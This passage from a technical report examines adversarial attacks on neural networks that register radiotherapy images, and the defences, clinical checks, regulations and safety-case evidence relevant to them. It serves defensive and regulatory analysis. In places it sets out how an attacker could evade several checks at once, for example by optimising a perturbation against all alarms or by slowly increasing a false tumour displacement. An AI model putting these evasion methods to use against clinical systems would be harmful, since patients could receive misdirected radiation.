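A cheaper option is to leave the network alone and filter the images before it receives them. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, tested three such defences on a network that outlines thyroid nodules:

- Denoising blurs the image slightly, then replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood.
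- Randomised preprocessing runs the network on five randomly rescaled and blurred copies and averages the outputs.
- The random ensemble also shifts the copies and changes their noise and brightness, then gives more weight to outputs that agree with the majority.

The researchers attacked images of 31 nodules without using the network's weights, with a limit of 500 queries per image. One attack strengthened speckle, the grain typical of ultrasound, near the nodule's edge. The other altered a band of spatial frequencies that carries much of the tissue texture. The table gives mean Dice overlap and, for clean images, the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance between the predicted and true outlines.

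| Defence | Dice, clean | Dice, speckle attack | Dice, frequency attack | Distance, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 32.9 pixels |
| Denoising | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 40.8 pixels |
| Randomised preprocessing | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 37.1 pixels |
| Random ensemble | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 37.3 pixels |

The defences recovered 28–36% of the Dice overlap lost to the speckle attack. None significantly improved Dice under the frequency attack, but with only 31 nodules the test had little power to detect a small benefit.

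Dietrich and McShannon call the loss of accuracy on clean images negligible. This is true of Dice, but the outline distance rose by 4 to 8 pixels. One unusual nodule accounts for much of the variation in this measure, so the rise may not be typical. A rise of that size would still matter in radiotherapy.

Randomised preprocessing needs an extra step in registration, because software that shifts or rescales one image of a pair has to undo the known change in each output before averaging. Blurring is simpler, and VoxelMorph tolerated it in the experiment by Kolenbrander and colleagues. But a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel removes about 99% of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel and only 5% of a wave 20 pixels long, so it would do almost nothing against a smooth bias field.

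### Attackers who know about the defence

Dietrich and McShannon computed their perturbations against the undefended network, but an attacker who knows about a filter can attack the filter and the network as one system. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) tested five published defences against this kind of attacker, four on classifiers alone and one on both classifiers and segmentation networks. They kept the perturbations within the size limits used in the original papers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the defended classifiers.

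| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual internal values | Chest X-rays | 95.2 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Average of several networks | Lung CT | 84.7 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Built-in denoiser | Chest X-rays | 85.5 | 43.2 | 3 |
| Adversarial training plus detector | Chest X-rays | 79.5 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial training plus detector | Retinal scans | 99 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
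| Modified network layers | Chest X-rays | 84.6 | 50 | 22.9 |

The first two defences worked almost perfectly against the original attack but failed almost completely against the informed one. The denoiser failed even though the attackers had no access to the target network's weights and worked on substitute networks. On brain MRI segmentation, the informed attack reduced the Dice overlap of the network with modified layers from 0.83 to 0.19.

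Levy and colleagues had to use a different base network for two of the defences, so their results for those two may not exactly represent the published versions. The pattern is still consistent enough to cast doubt on any defence that its developers tested only against an uninformed attacker, including the three ultrasound filters.

Adversarial training is more promising in this respect because it adds no separate component for an attacker to bypass. But it isn't sufficient by itself. The group of averaged networks also used adversarial training, and the group's accuracy fell to zero. Balli's failed first attempt suggests one possible reason, which is that whether the training works can depend on how developers generate the training perturbations.

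Detectors also raise false alarms. The detector in the table's first row records the values in the network's last hidden layer for clean images and flags any image whose values are unusual. Levy and colleagues set it to flag 5% of clean images. At that rate, a clinic that treats 40 patients a day would get two false alarms daily. If attacks are rare, nearly every alarm would be false, and staff might soon start to ignore them. The informed attack also reduced the detector's AUC from 0.97 to zero, which means the detector rated every altered image as more normal than the clean ones.

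### A guarantee for a continuous output

Certified robustness gives a bound that holds for every perturbation up to a given size, whereas an empirical test covers only the attacks that someone has tried. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, derived such a bound for object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes around objects in photographs. Their method, median smoothing, works without retraining on any network that outputs numbers.

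Take one output of a rigid registration network, such as the horizontal shift. Software makes many copies of the input images, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the median shift. Let $q_p(x)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the outputs fall for input $x$. If the perturbation $\delta$ has Euclidean length $r$, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, then

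$$q_{\Phi(-r/s)}(x)\;\le\;q_{0.5}(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(r/s)}(x)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $s=0.1$ and $r=0.1$, $\Phi(-1)$ is 0.16 and $\Phi(1)$ is 0.84. The attacked median therefore stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the outputs on noisy copies of the original images. If those percentiles are 1.8 and 2.3 mm, no perturbation of length 0.1 can move the median outside that range.

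The bound holds because the perturbation only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. When the centre moves by one standard deviation of the noise, any set of images that contained 16% of the original cloud can contain at most 50% of the new one. The images for which the network outputs less than 1.8 mm form one such set. After the attack, at most half the copies can fall in that set, so the median can't drop below 1.8 mm. Chiang and colleagues chose the median over the mean because a few extreme outputs can change the mean a lot.

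The bound is exact for the linear estimator. Noise of 0.1 spreads its output by 0.128 mm, and the worst perturbation of length 0.1 moves it by the same amount.

A realistic perturbation is too long for the bound to be useful. A change of 0.01 in each of 65,536 pixels has a length of $0.01\times\sqrt{65{,}536}=2.56$. With noise of 0.1, the lower limit is then the percentile at $\Phi(-25.6)$, a probability of about $10^{-144}$. No feasible number of noisy copies is enough to estimate that percentile.

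With 10,000 copies, software can bound percentiles down to about 0.03% with 95% confidence, which corresponds to $r/s\approx3.4$. At $s=0.1$, the guarantee covers perturbations up to a length of 0.34. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, that is 0.0013 per pixel, or a third of one grey level in 256. To cover a change of 0.01 per pixel, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.75, three quarters of the full brightness range, and little anatomy would remain visible. Chiang and colleagues denoise each copy to make the outputs more consistent, but this can't recover anatomy that the noise has hidden.

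The gap widens in 3D. The same change of 0.01 to every voxel in VoxelMorph's two brain volumes has a length of 37. Processing 10,000 copies at 0.45 seconds each would take 75 minutes per pair on one GPU, so the network would lose its speed advantage over conventional registration. If each limit on the displacement field's 20 million numbers has a 5% chance of being wrong, around a million of the limits could be wrong. A clinic could instead certify a few important numbers, such as the tumour's average displacement along each axis.

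A tight bound limits how far an attack can move the median from its unattacked value, but that value may itself be wrong. For example, a network that always returned a shift of zero would have a perfect certificate even if the images were misaligned.

Recent medical work on certification is also limited to small perturbations. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far an attack can distort the confidence scores of medical image classifiers, for perturbations up to a length of 0.1. It approximates the network's sensitivity from its gradient at the clean image, so the bounds don't always hold. On familiar data, they held for at least 90% of the groups of confidence scores tested. On data from a shifted source, with one common network design, they held for 23% to 57%. A manufacturer that can't certify the worst case could aim for the weaker goal of a low failure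 rate under random changes.

### Signing the image

Levy and colleagues conclude that hospitals would do better to protect the images than to add defences to the registration network. Mirsky also argues for conventional security in *The Integrity of Medical AI*, though he was one of the four researchers who tested the five defences. Hospitals have an advantage over the makers of self-driving cars because they control the image from the scanner to the treatment console. They can encrypt the traffic, update the computers and digitally sign each file.

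To sign a scan, the scanner calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and encrypts it with a private key that no other device has. The registration software recalculates the hash from the file it receives, decrypts the signature with the matching public key and compares the two hashes. Changing one voxel by one grey level makes the hashes differ. A signature can also cover the slice positions stored in the file. The DICOM standard has a field for signatures, and Levy and colleagues report that some scanners can create them.

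If the CT workstation had signed each scan before sending it, the signature would have exposed any change made by the device that Mirsky and colleagues hid between the workstation and the archive. A signature wouldn't expose a change made before signing, such as one to the detector's gain map, or a change made by someone who had stolen the private key. Levy and colleagues say that signatures "provably guarantee" that nobody has altered a file, but this holds only while the key stays secret and the receiving software rejects files with missing or invalid signatures.

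Signing images is more complicated in radiotherapy because legitimate software also changes them. If the planning system resamples a CT to a different voxel size, the original signature no longer matches. The system has to check the old signature and sign the new version, so it needs its own key and the same protection as the scanner. Both the planning CT and the day's CBCT need signatures, since an attacker could alter either. Hospitals whose equipment is too old to encrypt traffic may not be able to sign images either.

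Signatures also don't prevent errors that occur without an attacker. A CBCT with heavy scatter or metal streaks has a valid signature but can still cause the network to return a wrong alignment.

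## Would radiotherapy's present checks catch the error?

Staff would probably notice an error that puts a patient a centimetre out of position, because the bones in the two scans wouldn't line up on the screen. But they could easily miss a smooth error of a few millimetres inside an organ with little contrast, and so could the automatic checks that physicists now recommend. The studies behind these checks used phantoms and ordinary or simulated errors, so how the checks would handle an adversarial error has to be inferred from how each one works.

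### Tests before clinical use

The main guidance on registration is *Use of image registration and fusion algorithms and techniques in radiotherapy* (2017), the report of Task Group 132 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). It warns that poor documentation leads clinics to use commercial registration software as a black box. AAPM's list of reports, which runs to 2025, has no later one on registration, but other groups have built on the 2017 report. *MIRSIG position paper* (Lowther, Louwe and colleagues, 2022) does so for Australasian physicists. *Tools and recommendations for commissioning and quality assurance of deformable image registration* (Bosma, Hussein and colleagues, 2024), which followed an ESTRO workshop, endorses the report and adds advice on dose accumulation, which the 2017 report had left out.

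Before a clinic treats patients with new software, a physicist commissions it, which means testing it and recording the results. According to *Review and recommendations on deformable image registration uncertainties for radiotherapy applications*, Task Group 132 recommends a physical phantom (a test object) to check that the systems exchange images correctly, and digital phantoms, which are images deformed by a known amount. The review adds tests on five representative patients. *Image Registration II*, a teaching session on the Task Group's work, recommends end-to-end tests of imaging, registration and planning when the registration software is a separate system. Bosma and colleagues list the usual limits as 2–3 mm for target registration error and for the distance between outlines, and 0.75–0.90 for Dice overlap.

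These tests estimate how often the software fails on images like the test images. If a network registers 300 ordinary pairs correctly, a clinic can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of similar pairs. With five pairs, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Neither figure applies to an attack, and testing more patients would not help, because the attacker picks an input that fails, however rare such inputs are. In the linear example, random changes of 0.01 per pixel have less than one chance in $10^{5{,}300}$ of moving the answer by 2 mm, but an attacker can easily find changes of the same size that do.

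Routine tests have the same limitation. If a physicist registers the same reference pair every month, a network with fixed weights should return the same result. The test would reveal a faulty software update or damaged weights, but not a weakness to other inputs. A phantom scanned on the treatment machine is a better test, because its image passes through the same detector correction as a patient's. If someone had edited the detector's gain map, the phantom might register wrongly too.

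### What staff would see on the screen

*Proof‐of‐concept study of artificial intelligence‐assisted review of CBCT image guidance* (Neylon, Luximon and colleagues, 2023) describes clinics where therapists check every registration at the console during the treatment session. This is the only check made before the beam comes on. Physicians review the images daily, and physicists usually look at some of them in a weekly chart check.

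Therapists see the CBCT laid over the planning CT. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's output but not the anatomy a person sees, so if the network's shift is wrong by 10 mm, the two spines appear 10 mm apart. This makes the overlay a strong check on rigid registration. A 3 mm error also shows, as a doubled edge, but a busy therapist might accept it on a blurred CBCT. The check is weaker still if the physician has asked for a match to the liver rather than the bones, because the bones may then be several millimetres apart even when the registration is correct, and the liver's edge is often faint.

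A match to the wrong vertebra is a large error that can still be hard to see, because neighbouring vertebrae look alike and their edges can line up well. *Development and interinstitutional validation of an automatic vertebral‐body misalignment error detector* describes such errors as rare but serious, since they lead to treatment of the wrong site. Staff may notice the mistake from the ribs or from an organ at the edge of the scan.

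A second CBCT, taken after the couch has moved, would expose some attacks but not all. If an altered planning CT adds 3 mm to every shift the network outputs, a patient who needs a 4 mm shift is moved 7 mm, which is 3 mm too far. On the second scan the correct shift is −3 mm, but the network adds 3 mm again and outputs 0 mm, so no further shift appears necessary. A perturbation that worked only with the first CBCT would probably fail on the second, and the two outputs would conflict.

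It is hard to know how often staff miss errors. In *Results of an Artificial Intelligence−Based Image Review System to Detect Patient Misalignment*, Luximon, Neylon and Ritter (2024) point out that knowledge of misalignments relies on voluntary reports, which probably understate them, and that searching the archives by hand is impractical. They ran an automatic detector over clinical databases to look for gross misalignments in past treatments, though this method can find only the kinds of error that the detector recognises.

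### Automatic misalignment detectors

Neylon and colleagues used three neural networks, each for a different region of the body. Each network compares three slices of the registered CBCT with the matching slices of the planning CT and scores the likelihood of misalignment from 0 to 1. The researchers trained the networks on pairs that a clinic had aligned and on copies they had deliberately shifted. They set the alarm threshold so that at least 99% of correctly aligned pairs would pass.

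| Region | Simulated error | Errors detected | Correct pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest and abdomen | One vertebra too high or low | 95% | 99% |
| Head and neck | 10 mm shift | 89% | 99% |
| Pelvis | 10 mm shift | 89% | 99% |

A clinic that treats 40 patients a day would get about two false alarms a week, which staff could easily investigate. But the detectors would miss one vertebral error in 20 and one 10 mm shift in nine. The table also does not cover errors of 2 or 3 mm, which were enough to exceed the dose limits in spinal SBRT.

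The researchers then ran the detectors on 1,357 registrations from 197 previously treated patients. Three physicists reviewed 100 of these registrations, including the 50 with the highest scores. With the threshold chosen on these cases, the detectors flagged every registration the physicists thought needed investigation and passed 82% of the rest. That would mean about seven false alarms a day in the same clinic.

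The 100% detection rate is based on very few cases. The published figures imply that only about five of the 100 registrations needed investigation, and with five out of five detected, the true rate could be as low as 55%. Those registrations had already gone through to treatment, so the daily review doesn't stop everything a later reviewer would question. Some may have been acceptable compromises. In one case the researchers discuss, air in the bowel made an exact match impossible.

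The prototype runs at night, so it can protect the remaining sessions but not the one just delivered. A clinic could run such a detector before the beam starts, but an attacker could then target it as well, because it is a neural network that reads the same altered images. Levy and co-workers defeated a different kind of detector in this way.

### What the other checks would pass

The table gives predictions, not test results, for three errors. In the first, the network gives a couch shift that is 3 mm wrong. In the second, it returns a displacement field of zeros although the liver has moved 10 mm. In the third, it adds a smooth false displacement inside the liver, which is 3 mm at the centre and falls off as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 mm.

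| Check | Couch shift 3 mm wrong | Field of zeros | Smooth 3 mm error in liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual overlay | Flags it if staff look closely | Flags it at the liver's edge | Passes it |
| Limit on shift size | Usually passes it | Passes it | Passes it |
| Jacobian and folding | Doesn't apply | Passes it | Passes it |
| Inverse consistency | Depends on the reverse result | Passes it if both results are zero | Probably passes it |
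| Repeated runs with noise | Probably passes it | Probably passes it | Probably passes it |
| Conventional second algorithm | Probably flags it | Probably flags it | Uncertain |

A limit on shift size prompts staff to check again when the software proposes an unusually large movement. A 10 mm limit would flag a reported shift of 25 mm, but not one of 7 mm when the correct shift was 4 mm. It would also miss an attack that made the network report no shift, the result least likely to raise suspicion.

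The Jacobian determinant detects folding and extreme changes in volume. Bosma and colleagues give 0 to 2 as its general range, and 0.85 to 1.10 for the liver, based on MRI measurements of real tissue. With the smooth 3 mm error, the determinant stays between 0.91 and 1.09, so the error passes even the narrower test. The error's curl, a measure of local rotation, reaches only about 0.09, which is also within their limit of 0.2 for the liver.

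Folding tests also miss large errors in ordinary use. In the liver study by Kheil and colleagues, the single network folded 0.025% of voxels, the pair of networks folded 0.009%, and NiftyReg folded hardly any. Yet all three left organ outlines roughly 2 cm apart by the 95th-percentile measure.

Tighter limits would cause false alarms. The networks in that study had a standard deviation of 0.37 to 0.39 in the logarithm of the determinant, so local volume changes of nearly 50% were common. That figure covers the whole field, not only the liver, but a clinic that applied the liver's limits everywhere would reject almost every registration. Some true motion, such as the lung sliding along the chest wall, also looks like folding. Sideri-Lampretsa, Rueckert and Qiu (2025), in *Evaluation of Deformable Image Registration under Alignment-Regularity Trade-off*, argue that the acceptable amount of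 folding depends on the use. On brain MRI, some networks reached a higher Dice overlap than a smoother method but produced about six times as much folding.

### Registering both ways

Inverse consistency tests whether a registration agrees with its own reverse. Software registers the two images in both directions, follows a point from the first image to the second and back, and measures how far it ends up from where it started:

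$$\mathrm{ICE}(\mathbf p)=\big\lVert \mathbf u_{1}(\mathbf p)+\mathbf u_{2}\big(\mathbf p+\mathbf u_{1}(\mathbf p)\big)\big\rVert$$

Here $\mathbf u_1$ is the displacement field in one direction and $\mathbf u_2$ the field in the other. If the network outputs 7 mm in one direction instead of the true 4 mm, and the correct −4 mm in the other, the inverse consistency error is 3 mm. Bosma and colleagues give twice the voxel size as the usual limit. With 2 mm voxels the limit is 4 mm, so this error would pass.

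*Inverse consistency error for validating deformable image registration* (Loi, Fusella and colleagues, 2026) tested the measure on digital head-and-neck phantoms with known deformations, using a conventional algorithm from a commercial planning system. Across the largest tenth of the errors, the measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the true error. It also identified badly registered regions that comparing outlines had missed. But it underestimated the error overall, with a median of 0.8 mm against a true error of 1.6 mm.

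The inverse consistency check failed on large, smooth deformations of a uniform object. For deformations above 15 mm, the inverse consistency error stayed below 2.5 mm while the true error grew, because the algorithm's smoothness terms outweighed the image evidence in both directions. The researchers conclude that inverse consistency is necessary but not sufficient for accuracy. An attacker would want to produce this kind of smooth, consistent error because it could pass the check.

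Some registration methods are inverse consistent by design, so swapping the images reverses the displacement. An inverse consistency check can't catch the error in these methods, because the reverse result contains the same error with the opposite sign. With other networks, the attacker has to corrupt the registration in both directions at once, which should limit the damage somewhat.

Longer loops compare more registrations, such as those from Monday's scan to Tuesday's, on to Wednesday's and back to Monday's. An attack on one scan might make these registrations inconsistent. But Bosma and colleagues note that these measures describe the algorithm's behaviour on a set of images rather than the error of one registration. They cite an earlier finding that a version using at least four images underestimated the true error by a factor of about four.

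### Uncertainty estimates

Repeating a registration with slightly different images or settings can give an uncertainty estimate for a single alignment, as it can for a dose total. Under attack, this estimate could be badly misleading. In the linear example, random noise would hardly move an answer that is more than 3 mm wrong, so the software would report near certainty. The estimate might be more reliable for a deep network, since noise can sometimes disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. Bosma and colleagues point out that even in ordinary registration, sensitivity to small changes isn't necessarily linked to the actual error.

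Other researchers have trained networks to predict the registration error at each voxel. Bosma and colleagues call the idea promising but recommend using such networks "with caution, if at all", because they may fail on unfamiliar images and underestimate errors. An attacker could also try to fool the error-predicting network.

### A second algorithm

The best automatic check on a network's couch shift is probably to compare it with the shift from a conventional algorithm. In the earlier worked examples, the same perturbation moved the linear estimator's result so much further than a conventional search's that a 2 mm limit on disagreement would catch it. The size of this gap in real software is unknown. A second network would be a weaker check if it shared the first one's design or training images, because perturbations transfer best between similar networks.

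The limit on disagreement has to allow for ordinary errors. Suppose each algorithm has a random error of 0.7 mm along each of three axes, and the errors are independent. The two answers will differ by more than 2 mm on at least one axis in about one case in eight, or five patients a day in the clinic that treats 40. A 3 mm limit reduces this to less than one case in 100, but it would usually pass an attack that adds 2.5 mm.

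Disagreement between two algorithms is harder to interpret in deformable registration. Two sound algorithms may give different answers inside a uniform organ, because the image there doesn't determine the displacement and each algorithm fills it in from its own smoothness rules. Reithmeir, Spieker and colleagues explain in *From model based to learned regularization in medical image registration* that many deformations can fit the same pair of images, but only a few are anatomically possible. A 3 mm difference in the middle of the liver might come from an attack or just from different smoothness rules. Running a conventional second algorithm also removes most of the network's speed advantage, though a patient on the couch can tolerate a wait of about a minute.

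Many clinics can't yet run most of these checks. Bosma and colleagues acknowledge that much commercial software lacks the tools they regard as a minimum. For contour transfer, their minimum for each patient is a visual inspection of the registered image and contours, so in practice one person's visual inspection may be the only check on a transferred contour.

### Tracking during the beam

Therapists can check how a network has positioned the patient before they turn on the beam, but they can't review each result when a network tracks a tumour at 30 images a second. Each result takes effect within about 33 milliseconds, and a five-minute session produces 9,000 frames.

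Staff can still watch for slow changes. *Per-Irradiation Monitoring by kV-2D Acquisitions in Stereotactic Treatment* describes staff following the target by eye on flat X-ray images during SBRT for tumours in bone. Along each axis, CBCT scans showed positioning errors above 2 mm in only 2–3% of cases for spinal targets. But bone is easy to see and hardly moves with breathing, whereas a liver tumour moves constantly and may be invisible on a flat X-ray, which is why a network is used.

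Automatic checks must be fast and must not stop the beam too often. A check that wrongly rejects 1% of frames would interrupt a five-minute session 90 times. If the check stops the beam only after three rejected frames in a row, and false alarms are independent, interruptions fall to about one in 100 sessions. Real disturbances last longer than one frame, so the true number would be higher. Waiting for three frames would delay the stop by a tenth of a second, which would do little harm.

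An attacker could evade a limit on sudden jumps by increasing the false displacement gradually. If it grows by 0.1 mm per frame, it reaches 3 mm after one second, and no single step looks unusual next to breathing. A second X-ray view or an implanted marker would be a better check, provided that the attacker couldn't alter it too. However, implanting a marker requires a needle, which markerless tracking was meant to avoid.

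### Could an attacker satisfy every check?

Bosma and colleagues describe a basic dilemma in testing registration: any automatic measure of quality can also become something that the algorithm optimises, and then it no longer gives an unbiased test. They have developers in mind, but the same applies to an attacker. If check $j$ gives a score $C_j$ and raises an alarm above $c_j$, the attacker can look for the perturbation that solves

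$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;E(\delta)-\sum_j\lambda_j\max\big(0,\;C_j(\delta)-c_j\big)$$

where $E$ is the registration error and the weights $\lambda_j$ set the penalty for triggering each alarm. Most of the scores have usable gradients. The Jacobian determinant comes directly from the displacement field, the reverse registration uses the same network, and a misalignment detector is a network itself. A conventional second algorithm is harder to include but not impossible, since the attacker can estimate how each pixel moves the result of its search.

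Each added check should reduce the largest error that the attacker can cause, but experiments are needed to show by how much. For a deformable network, the reduction could be small in tissue with little contrast. The guidance relies on alignment measures where there are edges to compare and on plausibility measures where there are none, and neither catches a smooth error confined to uniform tissue. The 3 mm error in the liver meets the numerical limits for volume change and curl without being designed to.

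A wrong couch shift is harder to hide, because it moves the bones along with everything else. An attacker would have to keep the error small, perhaps 2 or 3 mm, to get past a careful therapist, but even an error that small can do harm close to the spinal cord.

The check that an attacker can't optimise against in advance is to have a person mark the same anatomical points in both images. Bosma and colleagues consider manual evaluation the only kind guaranteed to be unbiased for any future algorithm. It works only where there are points to mark, and marking 100 pairs of points takes 40 to 60 minutes, or 20 to 30 with software that helps find them. A physicist has time for this when commissioning the registration software, but not while a patient is on the treatment couch.

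## What would have to be shown before a clinic relies on such a network?

No law or official guidance in the EU or the US appears to set a numerical test of adversarial robustness for medical devices. A manufacturer and a clinic would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a regulator would have to judge whether they were right. One way to organise the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for one stated use.

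### What European law requires

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the manufacturer of registration software must follow the state of the art, manage risks that include information security, and tell hospitals what protection their computer networks need. The MDR doesn't mention adversarial examples, but Article 15 of the AI Act does. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as adversarial examples. It doesn't specify a perturbation budget, type of attack or passing rate. The measures can protect the system as a whole, so a manufacturer could argue that signed images and a second algorithm meet the requirement even if the registration network is still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

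These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act, leaving Article 15 unchanged but setting new start dates for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act itself lists, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that medical devices belong to the second group, so the later date applies to a registration network. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI received an exemption and medical devices did not.

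A device is high-risk by this route only if an outside body must assess it before sale, as one must for software that directly influences a radiotherapy machine. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. A manufacturer might describe its network as a convenience that saves therapists time, but a wrong couch shift could plainly endanger a patient's health.

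Networks sold before August 2028 are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly after that date. If a network is intended for use by public authorities, which may include public hospitals, its manufacturer has to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The exemption could discourage improvements, such as retraining an old network to resist attacks, if regulators would treat the new version as a significant change.

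Article 15 may also apply only in part. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where the MDR already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit the overlapping duties in the AI Act. The Omnibus separately makes compliance easier for products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but that act excludes medical devices. The technical standards that would normally turn such general duties into tests are late, as the European Union acknowledges in the preamble to the Omnibus.

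A further proposal, which the Commission published on 16 December 2025, could remove medical devices from the high-risk rules altogether. It is part of a reform meant to reduce the burden on device manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). Simmons & Simmons warns in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) that most AI devices might then be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Parliament's health committee supports removing duplicate requirements and wants the Commission to write specific rules for AI devices, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Because this is still a proposal, a manufacturer planning a product today should assume that Article 15 will apply.

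### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's guidance documents are recommendations, but manufacturers usually follow them because the agency reviews their applications. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software covers the whole life of a product, from training data to monitoring after sale. The threats to AI it lists include model evasion, in which someone alters an input to make the model give a wrong answer. The draft sets no limit on the damage a given perturbation may do.

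In its cybersecurity guidance, revised in June 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe who might attack the device and how, to test its defences and to list its software components. Engineers normally estimate a hazard's probability from past failures, but past data can't give the probability of an attack, so the FDA recommends judging a weakness by how easily an attacker could exploit it.

### A safety case for spinal SBRT

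Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a network that registers the day's CBCT with the planning CT for SBRT of spinal tumours, given as 27 Gy in three sessions. The network outputs the three shifts and three angles of a rigid registration, and the couch moves once a therapist approves them. The weights are fixed, and the safety case covers adults treated on one model of machine. The spine is a good place to start because bone is rigid and easy to see, so errors can be measured.

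Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building machine-learning safety cases, in 2021. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The method starts from a hazard in the whole system and uses it to define what the network has to do. Here the hazard is that the beam irradiates the spinal cord because the network outputs the wrong position.

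The requirement needs a tolerance in millimetres, which Wang's dose calculations for the spine help to set. By interpolation, an error towards the cord at every session would have pushed the cord dose past the physician's limit of 18 Gy at about 0.6 mm and to the recommended maximum of 20 Gy at about 1.5 mm. A reasonable requirement might be an error of at most 2 mm in any one session and at most 1 mm on average over the course, anywhere in the target or the neighbouring cord. This would have kept the cord dose in Wang's patient at around 19 Gy.

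That is still above the physician's limit, so the safety case also needs a condition on the plan. The clinic could recalculate each plan with a 1 mm shift towards the cord and use the network only if the plan still met every limit. Wang's patient would have needed a different plan or another method of positioning. Patient movement during the session and machine errors need an additional allowance.

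The tolerance also has to apply to individual registrations. For the spine, a limit on the median error, like the one for ART.1-US, would allow errors large enough to injure the spinal cord.

At the data stage of AMLAS, developers show that their images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Many people with spinal tumours have had surgery, so some images must show metal screws and rods. The images must also cover every level of the spine, since a network that works in the neck may confuse neighbouring vertebrae in the chest. Registration networks can fail outside their training range, so the training shifts should be larger than any that therapists are likely to leave before the CBCT.

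To verify the network, a separate team tests it on scans the developers have never seen. The team needs to know the correct alignment, which is hard to determine in real patients. It can move a phantom by a known distance, but a phantom has no bowel gas and doesn't breathe. It can also ask several physicists to mark the same points on both scans. If their marks differ by about 1 mm, the team needs many points per patient to verify a 1 mm requirement.

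The table sets out the main claims and the evidence each would need.

| Claim | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The network meets the tolerance on scans like those tested | Errors from at least 300 patients at several hospitals, plus tests on the clinic's own scans | Manufacturer, then clinic |
| Ordinary disturbances rarely cause a larger error | Failure rate for each patient under realistic noise, scatter, metal streaks and brightness changes | Manufacturer |
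| The software rejects altered images | Attempts to load scans with changed pixels, changed slice positions or missing signatures | Manufacturer and clinic |
| Staff or software notice the error if an altered image gets through | Attacks on the network and its checks together, at budgets stated in Hounsfield units | Manufacturer or an independent laboratory |
| Staff can treat safely without the network | Timed practice with the fallback procedure | Clinic |
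| Updates don't undo any of this | The same tests on the new version | Manufacturer, then clinic |

The claim about altered images depends on the threat model, which has to include someone who can reach the archive in the days before treatment, since the planning CT is the easier image to alter. The claim can't extend to someone who controls the treatment console, because that person could change the couch shift directly.

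### Ranking what could go wrong

Radiotherapy departments already have a method for deciding which failures to deal with first. In 2016, Task Group 100 of the AAPM recommended failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team of physicists, physicians and therapists maps every step of a treatment and lists what could go wrong at each. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how likely it is to go unnoticed, then multiplies the three scores. The scores below are invented to show how the method would apply to a registration network.

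| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Likely to go unnoticed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm error on a CBCT with metal streaks | 6 | 7 | 7 | 294 |
| Update makes the network less accurate | 4 | 7 | 5 | 140 |
| Match to the wrong vertebra | 3 | 9 | 4 | 108 |
| Altered planning CT adds 3 mm at every session | 1 | 8 | 9 | 72 |

The method works well for ordinary failures. If a second, conventional algorithm reduced the last score for metal streaks from 7 to 4, the product would fall from 294 to 168, and the team could compare that benefit with the cost of running the algorithm.

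Failure mode and effects analysis works badly for attacks because it ranks errors partly by how often they occur. Nobody has reported an adversarial attack on a radiotherapy clinic, so a team would probably give it an occurrence score of 1, which would put it at the bottom of the list. But once an intruder has a perturbation that works, the error occurs every time, and an occurrence score of 10 would put the same attack at the top with a total of 720. Either score can be right, depending on whether the team is considering an average clinic or one under attack. The team would do better to leave attacks out of the ranking and ask, as the FDA does, how much access, knowledge and effort an attack would take.

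### What 300 successful tests prove

Suppose the network fails on a share $p$ of all the scans it might meet. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 tests fails, the 95% confidence bound on $p$ is 1%, the same bound given earlier for commissioning. If one test fails, the manufacturer needs about 475 tests in total to reach that bound, and if two fail, about 630.

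The tests must be independent, but scans from the same patient are not. If the 300 CBCTs come from 100 patients with three sessions each, and anatomy that makes the network fail once makes it fail every time, there are only 100 independent tests and the bound on the failure rate rises to 3%. Results for small groups are even weaker evidence. If only 15 of 300 patients have metal implants and the network registers all 15 correctly, its failure rate for such patients could still be as high as 18%.

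A failure rate of 1% may not be good enough. A clinic that treats 100 spinal patients a year performs 300 of these registrations, so up to three could be wrong before anyone checks them. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the manufacturer would need 30,000 patients without a failure, which no company is likely to have before it sells the product.

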